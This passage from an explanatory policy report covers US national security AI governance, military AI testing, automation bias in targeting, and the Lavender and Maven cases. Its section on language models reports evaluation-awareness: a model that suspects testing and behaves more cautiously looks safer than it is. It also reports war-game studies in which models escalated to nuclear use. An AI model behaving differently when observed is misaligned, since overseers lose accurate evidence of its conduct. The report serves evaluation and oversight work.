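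If the courier was due within two days and testing would take three weeks, the chief AI officer could waive the test because it would create an unacceptable obstacle to a critical operation. The national security adviser would receive the reasons and the supporting evidence. People outside government would see the waiver only as part of an annual total.

### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11's policy has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay. "Adaptation" means adjusting commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building in-house where no commercial product is suitable. "Assurance" covers testing, security and protection against interference by suppliers or enemies. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use within the Constitution and the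 law.

The assurance pillar requires a system to have four properties: reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Steerability means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability means that they can monitor what it does and correct it. All four describe how well the system serves its operator. An agency could use a face-recognition tool that has all four to track someone it had no good reason to track, so that person's protection has to come from the accountability pillar and existing law.

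The White House left most of the detail to later documents:

- By 3 September 2026, the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were to issue a policy for governing AI in these systems.
- A classified annex was due the same day.
- By 3 October, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI, and agencies were to draw up a joint strategy for managing its risks.

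As of 5 December 2026, no governance policy or set of test methods appears to be public. They may still exist, since the test methods go to White House officials first and are published only "where appropriate", and a classified annex would not normally be public. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, according to its official text.

The governance policy matters most. NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to stay as close to M-25-21 as is appropriate, and M-25-21 has its own high-impact category and minimum practices. If the drafters follow M-25-21 closely, the policy could restore much of the 2024 system under another name. They could also decide that very little of M-25-21 is appropriate for intelligence work.

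| | NSM-25 framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Nine listed uses | No AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Uses needing extra care | A definition and a list of presumed cases | None named |
| Checks before use | Risk assessment, realistic tests, separate evaluation, bias checks | Rigorous testing in general terms, with methods to follow |
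| Operator training | Training on each tool and its failures, and against automation bias | A general curriculum on using AI and on its limits |
| Waivers | Written, up to a year, renewable | None for safety checks; one-year exceptions concern suppliers |
| Inventory | Every year, for high-impact uses | Reporting rules left to the governance policy |
| Publicity | Waiver totals, added categories and, where possible, oversight reports | No public reports required |
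| Nuclear decisions | Human in the loop | Not mentioned |

NSPM-11 has no waiver clause, but this does not make it stricter, because it lists no specific checks to waive. Its ban on censorship is arguably broader than the old one, which covered only unlawful suppression of speech. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting malfunctions and recovering from them, but its public text does not assign this work to anyone.

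### Rules that may have survived

Intelligence Community Directive 505, signed in January 2025, requires the intelligence agencies' shared system for managing AI risk to include at least the restrictions and minimum practices in the 2024 framework. The directive also requires a central registry of AI models, regular audits and a channel for anonymous complaints where appropriate. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI's recommendations. Readers of intelligence that AI produced or substantially influenced should normally see a notice, such as a watermark.

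It is unclear how much of this still applies. In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which could include the parts of Directive 505 that depend on that memorandum. But the directive also cites other legal authority, including the National Security Act of 1947, and agencies don't have to revise their policies until the new guidance comes out.

Statute sets firmer minimum requirements, because a president cannot rescind it. Section 3334m of Title 50 of the US Code, reproduced on Congress.wiki, requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance, across common uses such as translation and object recognition. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* adds that each agency must have its own chief AI officer. The law does not ban any particular use.

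Below all this are the ethics principles that Vought cited. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* lists six:

- respect the law and act with integrity;
- be transparent and accountable;
- be objective and equitable;
- put people at the centre of development and use;
- be secure and resilient;
- draw on science and technology.

The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* set out general norms that do not override law or policy. Directive 505 gave them more force by making adherence to the community's ethics guidance a minimum safeguard for civil liberties.

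### Whether the old rules slowed adoption

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. It does not name a delayed project or identify the mandates, though the framework did tell chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in agencies' AI governance.

The complaint is plausible, because assessments, data records and separate evaluations take time, and an official who fears blame may drop a useful tool before asking for a waiver. Yet the same fact sheet praises agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their products on classified military networks, announced in May 2026 while the framework was still in force. In March, ISOO, the government's office for classified information, had observed in *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026) that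 adoption was often outpacing the guidance. The old rules may have slowed particular projects, but they did not prevent rapid adoption overall. The charge about single vendors is harder to follow, because nothing in the framework favoured one supplier.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how, and replaces the framework's concrete steps with nothing comparable. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections extend to many non-citizens. A memorandum cannot remove those rights, but this wording could mislead an official who relied on it to decide whose data needs protection.

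Others were more positive. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the order to update military AI policies and the plan to recruit technical talent. Two former officials gave a mixed verdict in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz found more continuity than change, especially in keeping humans accountable, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, saw an attempt to combine speed with safeguards. Nguyen wrote that the Biden administration had sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas the new approach brings testing inside the national security agencies.

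EPIC has the stronger case on the public record, because no public list of duties has replaced the old one, which readers can still check. Horowitz may still be right about continuity if the unpublished policy restores the main checks.

### Buying personal data

Nguyen also asks who decides what counts as lawful surveillance, which matters a great deal for data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's past locations from a phone company. Federal law also limits what phone and internet companies may hand to the government. But a phone app can pass similar location data to a data broker, who can sell it to an agency.

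The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data sold on the open market. The National Security Agency later confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic, which show connections but not the content of messages. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

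Executive Order 12333 and guidelines approved by the Attorney General restrict how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans. A 2024 policy on commercially available information adds safeguards for sensitive data but does not require a warrant. Directive 505 applies that policy to data used for training AI and calls for further guidance on using AI to analyse information about Americans.

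AI makes purchased data more revealing. An analyst with a map can do little with a billion phone locations, but software can find the phone that was at one address every night, at a clinic on Tuesdays and at a particular rally, and link it to a name. If each purchase was lawful, NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance may not cover the result. The 2024 framework did not ban buying the data. It would have banned the search if the rally was the only reason for it, and otherwise might have required an impact assessment.

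### What outsiders can check

Most people who can examine secret AI systems work for the government. Congress's intelligence committees can demand briefings, and each agency has an inspector general and privacy staff with the necessary clearances. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed three members.

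National security AI is hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared surveillance, because they could not show that it would affect them. Someone wrongly flagged by an algorithm has the same problem, because the flag is secret. Even a plaintiff with evidence may lose if the government persuades a judge that the case would expose state secrets.

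The latest official review is also led by an insider. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads a new task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton oversees the agencies whose use of AI would be among the hardest for outsiders to examine.

### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its AI rules in one public directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive covers AI across the ministry, from weapons to office software, including tools that only give advice. Teams must assess and record ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the main parts of the ministry must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Like the American texts, JSP 936 is internal policy that the ministry enforces on itself and can rewrite.

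It does not bind Britain's civilian intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. But they face a stricter rule on bought data than American agencies do. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they generally need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine large datasets in which most people are of no intelligence interest, even if they bought the data. Since 2024, a lighter procedure has applied to data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

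## How military AI is tested and what testing can show

Most of the requirements described so far depend on testing. Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work, the 2024 framework barred high-impact AI if tests did not show that it worked as intended, and NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing but leaves the methods for later. How much confidence a test can justify depends on the number of trials, how closely they resemble real use, and whether the system has changed since.

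### From the developer's data to the battlefield

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the American armed forces should carry out operational testing of AI. The manual divides the data into four sets. Suppose a company is training software to recognise one model of enemy tank. The company trains the software on one set of images and uses a second to adjust its settings. It shares a third set with government testers, so that both measure the finished software in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves, and no image in it may appear in the others. Without that rule, software that had merely memorised the company's pictures could get a high score. The fourth set must also contain unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs.

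The table follows the software from the company's own tests into service.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Data that the developer holds | Accuracy scores and a record of known limits | Conditions absent from that data |
| Verification | The written specification and the finished system | Evidence that the system meets the specification | Mistakes in the specification |
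| Validation | The intended job and realistic tasks | Evidence that the system suits the job | Uses and surroundings that planners did not foresee |
| Operational testing | The complete system, its real users and a mock enemy | A judgement on whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system | Rare failures, and tactics that the mock enemy did not try |
| Monitoring after fielding | Records from real use | Warnings, fixes and decisions to test again | Errors that nobody discovers, and harm done before a fix |

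Operational testers examine the complete weapon because software can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to fit a drone's small computer. Under the manual, they also check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Other tests cover attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or disguising a target.

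After a system is fielded, testers help watch for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that makes the system's training out of date. They also support rollback to an earlier version if performance falls. Monitoring is harder in war than in most civilian work because nobody may be able to check the system's results. If a drone destroys a vehicle behind enemy lines, its operators may never learn whether it was a tank.

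According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and some models are too complex for engineers to see how they reach a result. The guidebook recommends bringing testers in early and adding formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what software can and cannot do.

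A later Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists runtime assurance among its methods. In runtime assurance, a simple, well-tested program monitors a complex one and takes over if the complex one exceeds a set limit. The simple program could turn a drone back at the edge of its assigned area, but only the complex software can attempt to tell a tank from a tractor.

The armed services have not agreed on how much evidence is enough. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that each service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force tool that predicts engine faults, Navy testers would start again and would not be required to read the Air Force's evidence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon does not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases,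 such as which testing terms to put in contracts. The Pentagon agreed to start doing so. It fully agreed with only seven of 13 separate GAO recommendations on weapon-testing policy.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Testers often need to show that a failure is rare when they have not seen one. If every trial has the same probability *p* of failure and no trial affects another, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

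Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone do not show that. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700.

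How much an error rate matters depends on how often people use the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System targeting platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At that volume, an error rate of 1% would put about ten wrong targets on the list in a day.

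Few programmes can afford 3,000 live trials of a weapon, so testers rely heavily on recorded data and simulation. Recorded data can make the number of independent trials look larger than it is. Suppose the 3,000 trials are video frames from 30 flights, and the software's mistakes depend mainly on the weather and light during a flight. The testers then have closer to 30 independent trials, and a bound nearer 10%. Simulated trials are informative only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world, which is why the manual requires testers to check the simulator as well.

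Even 3,000 independent trials support a claim only about the conditions in which they took place. Suppose the tank-recognition software passes all 3,000 in open desert, but in towns it mistakes other vehicles for tanks 5% of the time. If a tenth of its wartime targets are in towns, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit calculated from the desert trials. Passing more desert trials would lower that limit without making the software safer in towns.

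An enemy who adapts violates the formula's assumption that failures occur at random. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 10,000 fools the software. Testers who try 3,000 patterns at random have a 74% chance of seeing no failure. But an enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, making the software fail almost every time. Adversarial testing, in which specialists search for weaknesses as an enemy would, addresses this problem better than random trials, but it produces only a list of the weaknesses found, not a failure rate.

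Testing also has to start again after each update unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the tested behaviour. The January 2026 AI strategy tells officials to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release. Completing 3,000 trials in that time would take 100 a day and leave no time to study the results. Courtney notes that the services usually need three to six months to authorise software for their networks, and that is for authorisation alone.

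### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend it against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In March and April, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In another incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery that had mistakenly tracked it.

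The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, investigated how the Patriot had performed. Its public summary identifies several shortfalls, though it describes complex chains of events, often with too little data to establish the exact cause.

One was the equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal. It performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Testing had worked in this case, but the people who received the results had not acted on them.

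Another problem was that air defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky, and a battery could be "very much alone". The board wrote that some batteries had only a weak link even to their own battalion headquarters.

The board also found that the Patriot's operating procedure was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But in thirty days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, a false alarm was a greater danger than the designers had planned for. The board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for protected corridors for returning aircraft.

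The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so an error rate of one in a million could produce several incidents in a month. Testers would need about three million error-free trials to rule out a higher rate. No peacetime programme could run that many with real aircraft, so protection against such rare errors has to come partly from outside the weapon, as with the corridors.

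A military investigation traced the American jet's loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The board's findings suggest that the operators were not the only cause, since they had learned to trust the software that misidentified the aircraft. The board also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine missiles destroyed. The system would therefore have scored excellently on a test that measured only missile defence, its main job.

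### What changes with language models

Testers can check a tank-recognition system against a right answer for every picture. But a language model may have to summarise a hundred intercepts or propose responses to a blockade, and two experts could disagree about which draft is better. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a failure before they can measure how often the model fails.

A good result on one task is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025 and newer models may do better, but such a wide range is a reason to test each model on each job. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that benchmarks designed for military work are still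 scarce.

Wording can also affect test results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons and can win outright by launching them. When only the language was changed, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A tester who used only English would not have seen this difference. Staff will phrase their requests in far more ways than any test can include.

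A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Invented country names or a neat list of options can give the test away, and a model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if it treats a serious scenario as a game and takes risks that it would avoid in real work. Running more trials would not reduce either problem, because the extra trials would also look like tests.

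In the Japanese-language experiment, several models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The results therefore describe how the models play a game, and may not match what the same models would tell an officer who asked for advice. The difference does not prove that the models recognised a test.

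The Pentagon's written procedures do not yet cover generative AI, the category that includes language models. The Department of Defense manual, whose December 2024 edition appears to be the latest public one, does not apply to it, and the 2025 guidebook on developmental testing leaves it to later releases. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not expand its capacity to evaluate models when it cleared eight suppliers for its classified networks. According to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, it had also cut its operational test office in half.

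The models received some testing. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work in August. Security testing checks whether data could leak or an intruder could get in, so a model can pass it and still give bad advice. Earlier in the year, experienced users in five regional commands tried models from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Such trials involve real users, but they tend to rely on people who already know how to get good results.

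A more systematic effort began in March 2026, when the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that puts any supplier's model through the same tests. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the request also covered benchmarks written for government work. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported that officials want to assess new models continuously as they come out. ExecutiveGov notes that the project, called Mystic Depot, must also test whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. Testing people and models together is closest to how the military says it will use these models.

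### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models in war games for several years. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflicts between invented countries. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The 2026 studies use newer models and examine nuclear decisions more closely.

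In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

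Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, for a total of 14 plays. The table gives the share of those plays that reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
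| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling includes alerts and displays of force, so this is not the share of games in which both sides used nuclear weapons. In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game's accident rule pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Claude never reached it in 14 plays, but even if those plays were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

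Payne found that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its plays in games without a deadline and in all of its plays in games with one. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the cautious model.

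*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single multiple-choice questions. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times each, and collected 380,560 responses.

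In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The combined rate depended on the country the model advised, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

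The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get different recommendations. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

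GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Some of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games and the other counts single answers. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the studies. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating and, in some games, a deadline after which they would lose. GPT-5.2 therefore has no fixed rate of nuclear use that a military buyer could look up.

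Critics of such experiments object that no armed force lets a chatbot run a crisis by itself. A deployed model would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and staff officers could question or ignore its advice. Jensen and colleagues accept much of this. They say their questions do not approximate real use, that they have no human answers for comparison, and that any system in service needs its own evaluation. Their fixed options also left out some sensible answers. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses, often to combine diplomacy with pressure.

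The objection rules out using these rates to predict what a headquarters would do. It is weaker against the findings on instability, because a staff officer who receives one answer cannot know that the next run would have recommended the opposite. Human review might catch a bad recommendation, or the staff might come to treat the model's list of options as complete. Only a test with real staff, using the system as the military has configured it, could show which is more common.

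## Human approval in AI-assisted targeting

When software proposes targets, the person who approves the strike is the main safeguard against a bad recommendation. Most targeting software falls outside Directive 3000.09, and the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without setting a minimum review time. The value of an approval therefore depends heavily on what information the approver can see and how long they have to review it.

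### From sensor data to strike

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The table lists the steps a target goes through in such a system. Their order can vary, and the public record does not show how much of the legal and civilian-harm review the software now supports.

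| Step | What happens | Where AI enters | What the person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites, drones, radars and intercepts supply data | Computer vision labels possible targets | A yellow box around an object on the screen |
| Ranking | Staff ask for a type of target, such as missile batteries | Software lists the targets and ranks them by importance | An ordered list, without whatever the software missed |
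| Human check | An analyst accepts or rejects the label | Software brings related data together | The image, and any other source the analyst opens |
| Choice of weapon | Staff compare the available aircraft and missiles | An algorithm proposes and ranks the options | Time to strike, distance and fuel for each option |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Staff check no-strike lists and estimate civilian harm, and a lawyer advises | Software may supply data for the estimate | The target file, the map and the estimate |
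| Approval | A commander with the authority to order the strike decides | Software helps pass the request up the chain of command | Mostly a summary of the earlier steps |
| Strike and assessment | A unit attacks, and staff judge the damage | Software reads damage reports and proposes new targets | Video or images of the result |

Klare describes the ranking and the damage reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and writes that the system can produce a new target list within minutes of an attack. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026) describes a 2024 Pentagon release that mentions the help with approvals.

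By the time a commander decides, several people have handled the evidence. A label that an analyst confirmed in five seconds may look the same on the screen as one that took an hour. Missing information is even harder to notice. If nobody has entered a school in the database, the map looks the same as if there were no school. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains that under American procedure, intelligence officers should check for such gaps by comparing an outdated target record with newer data from the agency that supplies satellite imagery. That check only works if someone notices that the record is old and has time to follow it up.

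### How an approval can become empty

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day and an officer spends 20 seconds on each. The review takes about 5.6 hours, so one person can do it in a shift. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and the officer catches half of those, the officer approves 50 wrong recommendations a day. The next table varies the share of errors caught, assuming the officer never rejects a correct recommendation.

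| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved per day | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

In every row, the records would show that a human approved every target.

Longer reviews require more staff. At two minutes per target, the same list takes 33 hours and needs five reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift. At ten minutes, it takes 167 hours and 21 reviewers. A lone officer has a strong reason not to spend ten minutes on a doubtful case, because doing so uses the time allotted to 30 others.

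Extra time also helps only if the reviewer has other evidence. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors come from an out-of-date database, and reviewers check each recommendation against the same database. They will miss those 30 errors whether they spend 20 seconds or an hour on each.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, lowers the catch rate further. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In the hypothetical headquarters, 900 of the day's 1,000 recommendations are right, so the officer learns that agreeing is usually correct.

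Commanders can also decide much of the outcome before any reviewer sees a target, by setting the score at which software lists someone as a suspected fighter or the number of civilian deaths they will accept for a given type of target. If software gives 2,000 people a score above 90 and 10,000 people a score above 70, lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 8,000 names, with weaker evidence against each. An officer whose job is to confirm that each score is above 70 will approve all of them without making a mistake.

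### What experiments have found

Few controlled studies have measured automation bias in military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a target-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Over-reliance on AI was greatest among people who knew a little about it and lower among those who knew more.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice that was attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their first answer.

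In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). For the public, the two rates were almost the same. Telling operators honestly how well a system has performed may therefore be worthwhile, at least for people with some training.

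Both groups also made the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues put it at about 45% of trials in each group, which is probably too high. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

The comparison does not prove that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets had already done better in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Participants had only ten aircraft to identify, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people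 overlook something because the software did not flag it.

An earlier research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This could cancel out much of the gain from better software. Suppose an upgrade in the invented headquarters halves the errors from 100 to 50 a day, but reviewers relax and catch 20% of them instead of 50%. The number of wrong targets that pass review each day would fall only from 50 to 40.

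### Lavender and other Israeli systems in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli magazine +972 in April, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The account relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used the system. It also describes two related tools. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" monitors people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families, according to The Conversation.

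The military denied the central claims in a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The table compares the two accounts.

| Question | The magazine's unnamed sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that marked up to 37,000 people as potential targets | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of operatives to attack |
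| Who identifies the target? | The software, whose output officers treated as if it were a human decision | Analysts, for whom information systems are only tools |
| How careful is the check? | Often about 20 seconds, to make sure that the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| How often was it wrong? | In about 10% of cases, which officers knew | It gave no error rate |
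| How many civilian deaths were acceptable? | 15 or 20 for a junior fighter, and as many as 100 for a commander | Staff assess each strike, and do not carry it out if the expected harm is excessive |

*Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) repeats the totals and the error rate, Longreads (2024) quotes the passage on 20-second checks, and Nordot repeats the casualty limits. All three relay the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm it. If its figures are right, reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a person would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, and about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake.

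Lavender's existence is not in dispute. The Israeli military calls it "simply a database", but a database that combines intelligence about people can still produce a list of suspects, so the disagreement is largely about how officers used its output. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

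Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools Israel was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. That criticism would apply even if every officer had reviewed the results carefully.

Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers making decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main problem was the confidence threshold rather than hurried review. Individual officers would then be less to blame, but slower reviews might not have protected civilians, since the same strikes might have been approved under the same threshold.

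### Maven and the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds.

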